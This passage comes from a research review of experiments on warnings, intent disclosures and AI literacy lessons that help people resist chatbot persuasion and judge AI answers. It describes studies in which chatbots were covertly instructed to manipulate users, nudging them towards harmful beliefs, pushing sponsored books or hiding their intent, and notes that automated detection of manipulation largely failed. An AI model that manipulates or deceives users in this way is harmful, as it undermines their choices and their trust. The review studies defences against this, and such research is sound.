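People who were told the campaign's aims also found its methods less acceptable (by 0.34 points out of seven) and gave more support to penalties such as holding the organisation publicly accountable (by 0.35). A label disclosing only the use of AI had neither effect. A campaign that volunteered its aims would therefore lose influence and goodwill that a rival disclosing only its use of AI would keep. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that this could also deter governments and other public bodies from using chatbots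 to inform people.

The disclosure mostly weakened arguments based on accurate information. An automated check of 12,681 of the chatbot's factual claims rated 95.7% as accurate. People's resistance could still be reasonable, because a campaigner can mislead with true facts by leaving out those that favour the other side. But people who dismiss accurate facts may also end up knowing less about the policy. The experiment found evidence that the disclosure reduced persuasion, but it didn't test whether people understood the issue better, so it doesn't show that their judgement improved.

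### Alerts during the conversation

Users who are warned only before a chat have to spot the persuasion themselves during it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues built DISARM, a chat window that points out persuasion as it happens (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 2026). They tested it with 488 Americans who were asking for advice.

The participants chose from everyday topics such as overwork, meeting new people, and whether companies act in their users' interests. The system offered them topics on which their initial beliefs were relatively weak or uncertain. The chatbot, a Google Gemini model, had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful. For example, it might nudge a person who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Everyone had to send at least seven messages, and 238 of them had DISARM switched on.

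It works in four steps:

1. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice appears in the middle of the screen. It says that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest reply, which can be emotional, cognitive or social. Tags also appear on earlier replies that used a manipulative tactic, and a short tutorial explains the features.
2. From then on, a small tag appears under each new reply that uses such a tactic.
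3. A user who wants to know more can open a reply. DISARM highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic (flattery, for example), explains how it may work and describes the hidden aim it may serve.
4. A summary in the corner, modelled on a nutrition label, tracks the whole conversation. It gives the share of replies that used a tactic and describes what a healthier assistant would have done.

An earlier version had a detailed panel that stayed open beside the chat. In interviews with 12 people who tried it, Smith and colleagues found that most ignored the panel because it contained too much. The tags were more useful. One person had felt that the chatbot was pushing but could not say how until they saw it named in a tag.

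People without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale. People with it moved 3.3 points:

reduction = (15.3 − 3.3) / 15.3 ≈ 78%

Both groups became more confident in their beliefs, by about 11 points each. The alerts evidently did not leave people unsure what to think.

### Effects on trust in the chatbot and in AI

DISARM sharply lowered trust in the chatbot's intentions. People who saw the alerts rated its intentions an average of 3.51 on a seven-point scale, where higher scores meant better intentions, compared with 5.02 among those who didn't. The chatbot was secretly working against them, so the lower rating was closer to the trust the chatbot deserved.

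The alerts concerned the chatbot's motives, but they also lowered people's ratings of its competence, which averaged 4.09 with alerts and 5.09 without. Trust in its intentions fell further, both in points and relative to how much people's answers varied. This is another case in which information about one kind of trust also affected a different kind. People with DISARM were also less inclined to act on the chatbot's advice (3.23 against 4.24).

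Smith and colleagues asked participants about AI assistants in general at the start of the study and again near the end. By the second time, the researchers had told both groups that the chatbot had been manipulating them.

| Statement about AI assistants in general (1–7 scale) | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| They have their users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 (n.s.) | 4.61 → 4.18 |
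| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without double-checking | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

General trust fell in both groups, so the alerts cannot be the whole explanation. Learning that one chatbot had deceived them was probably enough to make people warier of others. The groups differed clearly only on the second statement, with a larger fall among people who had used DISARM, so the alerts may have further weakened the belief that assistants mean well. Because the researchers revealed the manipulation to everyone before asking again, the experiment can't show what the alerts alone would do to general trust.

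### What people did with the alerts

The researchers also classified the 1,927 messages that people with DISARM wrote. Even with warnings on the screen, people offered no resistance in 40.5% of the messages. They disputed the chatbot's claims in another 28.4%, often by pointing out a gap in its reasoning or explaining that its advice didn't suit their situation, and challenged its motives in only 4.6%.

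People who resisted the chatbot less moved further towards its aim (a correlation of .28). Arguing back might protect people, but it is equally possible that people who already disagreed with the chatbot were both more likely to argue and harder to persuade. The alerts included no advice on how to reply, and Smith and colleagues suggest that a future version could prompt users to ask for evidence or for the other side of the argument.

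### How much detail a warning needs

The general warning and the intent disclosure each removed about half of the chatbot's influence, while the most detailed notice removed over three-quarters. But the experiments used different models, subjects and measures, any of which could account for the gap, so the results don't establish which notice works best. For instance, Smith and colleagues' participants started out unsure of their beliefs, whereas many people already have firm views on the death penalty.

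Direct comparisons of more and less detailed notices suggest that detail matters less than this ranking implies. Orchinik and Rand found no benefit from revealing the chatbot's side, and in the older experiments a bare statement of persuasive intent worked about as well as a fuller warning. Giving people a reason to question the chatbot's aims seems to matter more. The general warning gave them such a reason without describing the particular chatbot, but the identity label did not give them one.

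DISARM's advantage may come from its timing. It interrupted people during the conversation and kept reminding them afterwards, whereas the general warning appeared only once. The alerts may also have helped by pointing to particular phrases, or simply by using the word "manipulative". Because the researchers tested all these features together, nobody yet knows which ones helped.

These percentages can also make the effects sound larger than they are. The intent disclosure changed people's answers by an average of 0.25 standard deviations, and DISARM changed them by 0.50. The older research on warnings found an average effect of 0.38, which is between the two. Warnings about chatbots seem to work roughly as well as warnings about human speakers have for decades.

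People may not have to trust AI less to resist it. Only Orchinik and Rand isolated the effect of a warning on general trust, and they found that it could halve persuasion with little or no loss of trust. One of the lessons about voice assistants did almost the opposite, lowering trust but hardly changing people's willingness to disclose personal information. Measuring trust is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people believe or do.

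### When shoppers got a warning

A warning about a chatbot's aims doesn't always have much effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose a book they expected to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running one of five leading models.

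When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored one. When it was instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% did. The researchers warned another group beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and put a "Sponsored" label on those books. In that group, 55.5% chose one, which was not a statistically significant difference from 61.2%.

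The warning may still have had a real but limited benefit. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range from a 12-point fall to a one-point rise. Even a 12-point fall would have removed only about a third of the increase caused by the chatbot's sales talk. The warned and unwarned groups also came from separate studies about two weeks apart, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment.

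Part of the explanation may be that little was at stake. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so choosing one was not necessarily a mistake. The older research also suggests that a warning would have a weak effect on such a topic.

The label may also have drawn attention to the wrong thing. Salvi and colleagues found that people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats to its descriptions of the other books or described them flatly. A "Sponsored" label shows who paid for a recommendation, but not that the chatbot is underselling the alternatives. Sometimes the chatbot presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

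A later step in the experiment supports this explanation. People could keep their book or take a dollar, and they could change their minds after the researchers explained the whole set-up. The share who kept the book then fell by about five percentage points. It fell just as much among people who had seen the warning and labels, so they apparently learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

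Choices may also be harder to change than opinions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, disclosures often changed how people rated AI-generated content more readily than what they selected or shared. The three main studies mostly measured stated opinions and beliefs, so they may overstate how much a warning would change what people buy or do.

### Warnings in everyday use

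Researchers had set up every chatbot in these experiments to persuade people, so a warning about its aims was always justified. In most everyday conversations, such as one about removing a wine stain, people have little to gain from suspecting the chatbot's motives. None of the three main studies warned people and then gave them an honest, neutral chatbot, so they don't show whether people can tell when to be suspicious. Orchinik and Rand say future work should test this, and also test whether warnings weaken beneficial persuasion, such as an AI's efforts to correct a conspiracy theory.

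DISARM has a similar problem with individual replies. If it flagged harmless encouragement as flattery, users might reject good advice or stop reading the tags. If it missed a tactic, they might assume the untagged reply was safe. The experiment avoided most such errors because the tags came from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, stating which tactic it would use.

A real product from another company would not usually share its plans, so the system would have to detect manipulation from the conversation alone. Smith and colleagues tried this on 100 replies and gave up. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was only .35 to .49 between two of the researchers, and .01 to .11 between an AI classifier and those researchers. Better software might close some of that gap, but judging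 by the researchers' scores, people don't fully agree on what counts as a manipulative reply.

It is also unclear how long the protection lasts. All three studies asked for people's views immediately after one conversation. In daily use, the same warning might appear hundreds of times, and people may stop noticing it, as many do with computer security warnings. Nobody has yet tested this with warnings about a chatbot's aims. Smith and colleagues tried to limit the problem by interrupting people only once and making the later explanations optional.

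People outside an experiment can also leave the conversation, but participants had to complete a minimum number of exchanges before they could move on. Those who knew the chatbot's purpose might otherwise have closed the window. Leaving would protect them from a manipulative chatbot more completely than any counterargument, but they would also miss any useful information it had.

Intent disclosures also depend on the honesty of the deployer, the company or campaign that sets up the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the chatbot's real instructions because they had written them. A dishonest deployer could describe its aims misleadingly or omit them, and users would be unlikely to notice. When Salvi and colleagues told their shopping chatbot to conceal its intent, 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% reported noticing any bias. For this reason, Rauchfleisch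 and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit.

A school, a browser or a public health service could show a general warning without the deployer's cooperation. But the warning would be the same for every chatbot, so users would still have to work out which ones to distrust.

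## Lessons and warnings about how chatbots fail

A chatbot can mislead people even when nobody has set it up to, by inventing a source, misreading a question or making an arithmetic error. Lessons and warnings about these errors range from a line of small print to a two-hour class.

Lessons and warnings about how chatbots fail need to achieve more than warnings about a chatbot's aims. One such warning, in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, roughly halved a chatbot's influence, but people could achieve that by resisting everything it argued for. Someone who asks about a rash or a tax form wants to keep the right answers and reject only the wrong ones, and knowing that some answers are wrong isn't enough to identify them.

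### The line under the chat window

ChatGPT and Gemini always display a notice that they can make mistakes. In October 2023, researchers in Germany tested a slightly more detailed warning. They asked 508 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice on sunscreen containing nanoparticles, and showed them a conversation between a user and a fictional chatbot called ChatAI. Before seeing the conversation, some participants, chosen at random, read that the sources of the chatbot's data were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality.

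The disclaimer made no detectable difference to how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. They rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but the effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. Many participants had paid little attention, since 55% failed a question about whether they had been told where the data came from, but excluding them did not change the result.

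Everything ChatAI wrote about sunscreen was correct, so lower trust would not have been an improvement. The information in Liao and Sundar's health experiment was false, but a small warning icon didn't lower trust there either. A notice that looks the same under every answer gives users no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

In a second experiment, the German researchers showed 1,059 people the same information either all at once or gradually, as in a live chat. People found it more credible when it appeared gradually, whether it came from the chatbot or from a scientist. Gradual display has nothing to do with accuracy, yet it changed people's opinions when a direct warning about quality had not.

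### Fuller warnings about health advice

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a more detailed warning works better than the line "AI can make mistakes". Of their 500 participants, a baseline group of 116 saw only that line, and the other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card named a risk, explained it, showed an example of a bad reply to a health question and said what was wrong with the reply. In one example, someone says they and their partner are thinking of starting a family, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband.

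There were four versions of the cards:

- general risks of language models
- risks of using language models for health
- general risks, after an explanation of how the models work
- health risks, after the same explanation

The explanation included the points that a model generates text from probabilities and that its statements are hard to trace to a source. Everyone then saw the same five chatbot conversations, on diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, and answered questions about chatbots in general.

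People who had read any of the cards trusted chatbots less for health information than the baseline group did (2.73 compared with 3.13 on a five-point scale, *d* = −0.45). The cards on health risks lowered trust more than the cards on general risks did (a further *d* of −0.26). Explaining how the models work may also have lowered trust a little, but the effect was not statistically significant (*d* = −0.21, p = .071).

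The baseline group read no cards, so some of the fall may have come from spending several minutes on the problems of AI, as in the studies of voice assistants. That can't explain the extra effect of the health cards, because everyone in that comparison had read about risks of some kind.

Zhou and colleagues had also expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot for health information, but they found no detectable difference. Confidence was 3.85 among people who had read the cards and 3.97 among those who hadn't. Participants' comments suggest a reason, since many wrote that they should verify important information but few said what they would verify or how.

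Some people took the wrong lesson from the examples. One concluded from a card about privacy that an AI was "able to pull a real person's medical records". Others thought the examples were unrealistic, and one wrote, "This AI gives substantially worse responses than any I have used." Language models improve quickly, so a lesson that relies on last year's mistakes may soon stop convincing the people who use chatbots most.

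### Who changed their minds, and about what

Before the cards, participants answered two test questions about language models. In the baseline group, those who knew least trusted chatbots most and were surest that they could decide when to use one. The cards lowered trust most among these people, which narrowed the gap between them and the better informed. Confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot rose only among people who already knew more, and fell most among people who said they don't enjoy effortful thinking.

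This pattern is plausible, because a warning is easier to apply if you already have some idea of how the system works. But the test had only two questions, and the researchers checked at least ten combinations of trait and outcome for such differences. The result for confidence (p = .001) is less likely to be a fluke than the one for trust (p = .033).

The researchers also asked people how comfortable they felt using a chatbot, and using an ordinary web search, for five kinds of help. The table shows how much the cards shifted people's preference from chatbots towards search.

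| Kind of help | Change in preference for chatbots (*d*) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Living with a condition or impairment | −0.30 | .008 |
| Medical questions | −0.29 | .006 |
| Therapeutic support for mental health | −0.25 | .055 |
| Healthy lifestyle | −0.11 | .441 |
| Emotional company | −0.07 | .596 |

Emotional company was the only kind of help for which every group preferred a chatbot to a search engine, and the cards barely affected that preference. Zhou and colleagues suggest that lonely people value getting an immediate reply without being judged, and that they notice these benefits more readily than the risks. The comparison also favoured the chatbot, because a list of web pages offers little company. People might have answered differently if the alternative had been a friend or a helpline.

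Zhou and colleagues describe the cards as a corrective for over-trust, but the evidence for this is indirect. They did not measure how good chatbots are at the five tasks, and average trust in the baseline group was close to the middle of the scale. Participants never had to accept or reject advice. The experiment provides good evidence that detailed warnings lower trust, but it did not test reliance or discernment.

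### A short text for Estonian pupils

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, did measure which recommendations people accepted. They randomly assigned pupils in their last year of school to read either a full text about ChatGPT or only its opening part, which introduced the program and its strengths. The full text also explained that ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text from statistical patterns, described its limitations with screenshots of real errors, and gave tips on using it well. On average, pupils spent 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the short one.

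All the pupils then tried eight puzzles from a maths competition for younger children. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and half of these answers were wrong. In one puzzle, the model had to match four people to four ages and used an age that wasn't on the list. For each puzzle, pupils said whether they would use ChatGPT's answer, and those who said no chose from four other answers.

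| | Full text (19 pupils) | Short text (17 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected a right answer (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Discernment (right answers accepted minus wrong answers accepted) | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |

The difference in over-reliance was not statistically significant, but the increase in under-reliance was (p = .025). Pupils who had read the full text showed lower discernment, though a gap of this size could easily arise by chance in such a small group. There is no sign that the text improved their judgement.

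With only 36 pupils, the experiment was also too small to show that the text failed to reduce over-reliance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the change in over-reliance could plausibly be anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. The estimated increase in under-reliance is also imprecise, ranging from 2 to 33 points.

The simplest explanation for that increase in under-reliance is that the text made pupils more reluctant to accept any of ChatGPT's answers. Puppart and Aru find the increase hard to explain because, they argue, a general reluctance should have reduced over-reliance as well. But over-reliance did fall by seven points in this sample, and the true fall could have been as large as the rise in under-reliance.

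Several details of the design could have widened the gap between the groups. The short text mentioned only ChatGPT's strengths, so it may have encouraged pupils to accept its answers. The researchers also excluded five pupils for reading the full text in under 30 seconds, which removed careless readers from only that group. A pupil who preferred to solve a puzzle alone counted as under-relying whenever ChatGPT was right.

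Taking longer didn't help pupils tell ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones either. Those who spent longer on the wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −.41), but those who spent longer on the right answers also rejected more of them (.35). Pupils also needed mathematics that they couldn't learn from a text about ChatGPT. When they rejected a wrong answer, they found the right one in only 22 of 69 cases, not much better than guessing among the four options.

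### Why earlier texts seemed to work better

Two older experiments were more encouraging. Puppart and Aru describe one from 2021, in which Chiang and Yin briefly warned people that an AI system performs worse on data unlike its training data. The warning made people less likely to follow the system's errors. In the other, from 2023, Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, which means that discernment improved.

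The difference may be due to chance. The Estonian experiment was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit, so the three results may conflict less than they seem to.

The lessons also differed in how well they helped people tell which answers were likely to be wrong. Chiang and Yin told people when the system was likely to fail, so people could become more cautious with unfamiliar cases and keep trusting it with familiar ones. The Estonian pupils read that ChatGPT makes reasoning errors, but all eight puzzles required reasoning, so they had to work through the puzzles themselves to find out which answers were wrong.

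Pupils may also already have known the main message. Those who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not detectably better informed about its limitations. By the autumn of 2024, many 18-year-olds had probably seen a chatbot make things up. The same warning may have been new to people in 2021.

Finally, Puppart and Aru point out that the earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, and people may trust those differently from a product they know. Four minutes of reading may not change the opinion of someone who has used ChatGPT for a year. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a much larger experiment that gave different texts to similar people using the same chatbot.

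### Lessons with practice

A longer lesson in which pupils practised with a chatbot had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French school for pupils aged about 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why these models make mistakes, and discussed some faulty answers. Then, in small groups, they worked through a set of questions for a chatbot. They predicted whether each question would get a good answer, tried it, and improved the question if it didn't.

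Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question. Half of the suggestions left out something important, but the pupils didn't know this.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested question when it was incomplete | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Used the suggested question when it was complete | 74.4% | 79.2% (n.s.) |
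| Asked a follow-up after using an incomplete question | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils who had attended the workshop were less willing to use poor questions and about as willing to use good ones. This is the pattern one would hope for, unlike the Estonian result. Their opinions of whether the chatbot had answered correctly also followed the quality of the question more closely. However, the workshop group did not score significantly higher on a standard measure of how well pupils told good questions from poor ones (p = .15).

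The workshop may have helped pupils respond to problems more than notice them. Untrained pupils tended to get worse answers when they replaced a good question with their own than when they kept it, but trained pupils did not. The trained pupils had practised rewriting questions, whereas a warning would only have told them to be suspicious.

Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to groups by timetable instead of assigning pupils at random, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The difference in final scores was small, and nobody tested the pupils again after a longer gap. The experiment was also a more direct measure of how pupils questioned a chatbot than of whether they believed its errors.

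Wording requests better can also improve a chatbot's answers. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People who started with a poorer ranking got poorer advice, because the assistant tended to build on what they had told it. After training in how to word their requests, participants got better advice, and the assistant repeated less of their own mistaken ranking back to them. But the advice still contained some errors, and the researchers doubt that training users is enough without changes to the assistant itself.

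### Playing the part of a language model

Fan and colleagues took a different approach with LLMimic, the interactive tutorial whose effect on trust was no larger than that of a video on the history of AI. It takes about 15 minutes, and learners play a language model going through its training:

1. In pre-training, they predict the next word of a text from a list of options with probabilities attached. Some examples show how a model picks up stereotypes, such as that a nurse is a woman.
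2. In supervised fine-tuning, they learn to answer questions by imitating model answers. They also produce persuasive messages about losing weight.
3. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they choose between two acceptable replies and earn a reward for picking the one that people would prefer. This stage also shows how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

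A score goes up or down after each choice, and a short explanation follows.

The researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults to the tutorial or the video, and then to one of three conversations with a chatbot. One chatbot asked for a donation to Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means, for no particular cause. The third helped people choose a hotel and promoted certain hotels as "featured". Participants knew they wouldn't really have to pay.

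Across the three conversations, people who had done the tutorial had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted (an odds ratio of 0.58, p = .045). This does not mean that 42% fewer people were persuaded. In the video group, 32.4% agreed to pay the chatbot that had no cause. If the tutorial's effect was the same in every conversation, the figure would fall to about 22%:

odds after the video = 0.324 / 0.676 ≈ 0.48

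odds after the tutorial = 0.48 × 0.58 ≈ 0.28, or about 22%

The confidence interval runs from a 65% reduction in the odds to a 4% reduction, so the true effect could be large or negligible.

### An effect without a known cause

Fan and colleagues measured trust after the lesson but before the conversation, so the conversation itself could not have changed people's answers. This avoids a problem with many of the studies that link trust to behaviour. They used the same kind of mediation analysis as in the flood-barrier experiment to ask whether the tutorial worked by lowering trust or by raising AI literacy:

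through AI literacy: 0.27 × (−0.04) ≈ −0.01

through trust: −0.01 × 0.04 ≈ 0

Neither AI literacy nor trust explains the result. The tutorial raised AI literacy, but people with higher literacy scores were no harder to persuade. Trust fell about equally in both groups, so it can't account for the difference between them. The experiment shows that people can become harder to persuade without losing more trust than a comparison group. It doesn't rule out an effect of trust on persuasion, because it never produced two groups with clearly different levels of trust.

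The tutorial may have worked because it taught learners about persuasion. They wrote persuasive messages and saw how emotional appeals work, and the video had nothing comparable. They may have recognised the same methods in the conversation a few minutes later. If so, LLMimic worked as a lesson about tactics, and its account of how models are trained may have added little. Testing a version without the persuasion material would show whether the account of training helps on its own.

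People who had done the tutorial were also less likely to give to charity, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build resistance to good and bad requests alike. They still see signs of discernment, because among people who agreed to pay, the tutorial group offered more to the charity than the video group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the tutorial affected who refused, so the comparison isn't fair.

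People who had done the tutorial also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful and socially responsible. The researchers took this as a sign that people could still recognise ethical persuasion. However, in their own analysis, this chatbot used biased information in 23.2% of its sentences, more than either of the other two, so the higher truthfulness rating is weak evidence of better judgement.

### Do people know how much they know about AI?

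The LLMimic experiment measured AI literacy by people's ratings of their own knowledge and skill. Many courses measure their success the same way, but such ratings are a poor guide to what people know.

*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared how 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan rated their own AI abilities with how they scored on a multiple-choice test set in classroom situations. In one question, they had to pick the task that would suit a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. Self-ratings and test scores were only weakly correlated (.07 to .24).

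The researchers also grouped teachers with similar patterns of scores. One group of 43 rated themselves highly but scored low on the test, while another group of 59 rated themselves low but scored about average. When they analysed teachers with and without previous AI training separately, a group that overrated itself appeared only among the trained teachers. Training may raise confidence faster than knowledge, but the study can't establish this, since more confident teachers may be more likely to sign up for a course.

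*Beyond AI Literacy* pools three other comparisons of self-ratings with test scores and finds a correlation of .055, with an interval that includes zero. All three came from one research programme in German-speaking countries, so the result may not apply to other groups. In the French school, pupils' opinions about AI and their own use of it had practically no correlation with their scores on the science problems (.01).

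### Does AI literacy go with better judgement?

Evidence is mixed on whether people who consider themselves AI-literate make better decisions. In the six-question experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who rated themselves more familiar with AI handled the chatbot's errors better.

In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, however, people who rated their AI literacy higher thought the assistant less competent, yet were more likely to follow it and reject the experts' budget. The researchers suggest that these people may have been overconfident in their assessment of its advice, or may have followed the advice without thinking highly of the assistant. The budget had no right answer, so this reliance wasn't necessarily a mistake.

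*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) shows overconfidence more clearly. In the study, 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the admission test for US law schools. Participants overestimated their scores by about four points, and those with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately. In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a statement from the Finnish research institute HIIT, senior researcher Robin Welsch suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI.

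Overconfidence can also lead people to trust a chatbot too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people by He and colleagues in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice that they should have taken. People who overrate what they have achieved *with* an AI may make the opposite mistake and see no reason to check its answers. A course that only makes people feel more capable could encourage either mistake.

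Tested knowledge looks more useful, although most of the evidence concerns trust. Besides the result from Zhou and colleagues, *Beyond AI Literacy* describes a study of 800 internet users in Israel by Klein-Avraham and colleagues. People who better understood how to evaluate AI output and how AI affects society trusted it less, but lower trust doesn't necessarily mean they used it better.

The review describes an experiment in which Jin and colleagues gave 83 people a knowledge test and a self-rating questionnaire, then had them do tasks with a generative AI system. Test scores predicted how well people did on the tasks, even after the researchers accounted for starting ability, but self-ratings did not. The study was small and included no teaching, so it can't show that a lesson would have helped. But it is a good reason to judge a course by what people can do with a chatbot afterwards rather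 than by how much they think they have learned.

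## What is lost when trust falls

People who trust a chatbot less usually accept fewer of its answers, including the right ones, as Yazan and colleagues found in their six-question experiment. The role-play tutorial by Fan and colleagues made people less likely to give money both to a chatbot with no cause and to a charity. Whether a fall in trust helps depends on how often the assistant is wrong, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and whether the user can tell right answers from wrong ones.

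### Telling answers apart

Signal detection theory treats the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as separate from a general tendency to accept or reject answers. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, traces the theory to research on radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every blip catches all the planes but raises many false alarms, while one who reports only the clearest blips raises few false alarms but misses some planes. The two may be equally good at telling a plane from static.

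A chatbot user is in a similar position. Right answers tend to look more convincing than wrong ones, but the two overlap, so the user has to decide how convincing an answer must be before accepting it. Two numbers describe the result:

*d′* = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

*c* = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

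The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Discernment is *d′*, which is 0 for someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The general tendency is *c*, which is negative for people who lean towards accepting answers and positive for people who lean towards rejecting them. A warning that only makes people stricter raises *c* without changing *d′*.

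*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that researchers who measure only accuracy and agreement with an AI can't tell whether its design has changed how much evidence people demand.

Subtracting one acceptance rate from the other is a simpler measure of discernment, but it can give a different result. After a warning, the invented user who grew more suspicious went from accepting 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones to accepting 75% and 45%. The gap stayed at 30 points, but her *d′* fell from 1.03 to 0.80. The z function stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a few points are harder to gain, so accepting 90% of right answers counts for more in *d′*.

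### The Estonian lesson in numbers

The experiment by Puppart and Aru, in which Estonian pupils judged ChatGPT's answers to maths puzzles, recorded both kinds of mistake. These figures come from the group averages:

| | Short introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Discernment (*d′*) | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General tendency (*c*) | −0.51 | −0.15 |

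Pupils who had read the full lesson were stricter, but they also seemed worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the lesson had only made them stricter, and their ability to tell the two apart (*d′*) had stayed at 0.73, they would have accepted about 42% of the wrong answers, but they accepted 49%. The drop in *d′* could easily be due to chance, because its margin of error is, by a rough calculation, about 0.6 in either direction.

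For every 100 wrong answers, the lesson saved about 7 mistakes, and for every 100 right answers it added about 18. If *q* is the share of answers that are wrong and both mistakes cost the same, the lesson reduces mistakes only when:

*q* × 7.2 > (1 − *q*) × 17.7

*q* > 17.7 / (7.2 + 17.7) ≈ 0.71

ChatGPT would have to be wrong more than about 71% of the time, and few people would use an assistant that bad. In the experiment, ChatGPT was wrong on half the puzzles, and mistaken decisions rose from 37.5% to 42.8%.

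Mistakes rarely cost the same, however. The lesson breaks even when accepting a wrong answer costs this many times as much as rejecting a right one:

cost ratio = (17.7 / 7.2) × (1 − *q*) / *q*

If 10% of answers are wrong, the ratio is about 22.

This illustration is based on 36 people. The increase in rejected right answers was statistically significant, but the fall in accepted wrong answers was not. If both effects were at the favourable ends of their plausible ranges, the lesson would do more good than harm once about 8% of answers were wrong. If both were at the unfavourable ends, the lesson would make pupils accept more wrong answers and would do harm at any error rate.

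The calculation also counts every rejected error as a success, but a pupil who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one, and pupils did so in only about a third of cases. Pupils who rejected a right answer could not get the question right, because the researchers removed ChatGPT's suggestion from the remaining options. If only correct final answers count as successes, the break-even point rises from 71% to about 89%. Someone at home who rejects a right answer can still find it elsewhere, so rejection does less harm when a good textbook or a helpful pharmacist is available.

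### What changes as assistants improve

A general reluctance to accept an assistant's answers does more harm when the assistant is more accurate. The table applies the Estonian figures to different error rates, assuming that the lesson would change people's behaviour by the same amount at each rate.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Times worse that accepting a wrong answer must be |
|---|---|
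| 50% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 10 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 1% | about 240 |

Real error rates vary widely by subject. Stafford quotes a 2025 study of AI answers about the news, led by the BBC, in which 20% had major accuracy problems such as invented details or outdated information. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten sets of data on people who received advice from an AI, including four on skin cancer or bowel lesions. Across all ten, the AI was wrong 23% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 8. If a medical system improved from that error rate to 5%, the ratio would rise to about 47. A missed cancer may well be 47 times as bad as an unnecessary second opinion, but a missed error in an answer about a cold usually isn't.

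Errors also become harder to catch as they become rarer. Suppose a user with a *d′* of 2, who tells right answers from wrong ones far better than the Estonian pupils, is just strict enough to make the fewest mistakes overall. If half of the answers are wrong, she accepts 16% of the wrong ones. If a tenth are wrong, she accepts 54% of them, and if one in a hundred is wrong, 90%.

Her skill is the same each time. When nearly every answer is right, one that looks slightly odd is still probably right, so it makes sense to accept it. Her total mistakes fall from about 16 in every 100 answers to 1, but almost all of those that remain come from accepting wrong answers. Real users may do worse, because people who rarely see errors get little practice at recognising them and may stop looking.

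### Good advice that people turn down

Most of the chatbot experiments in earlier sections found that people accepted too much of what the AI told them, but Berger and colleagues found that people accepted too little. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

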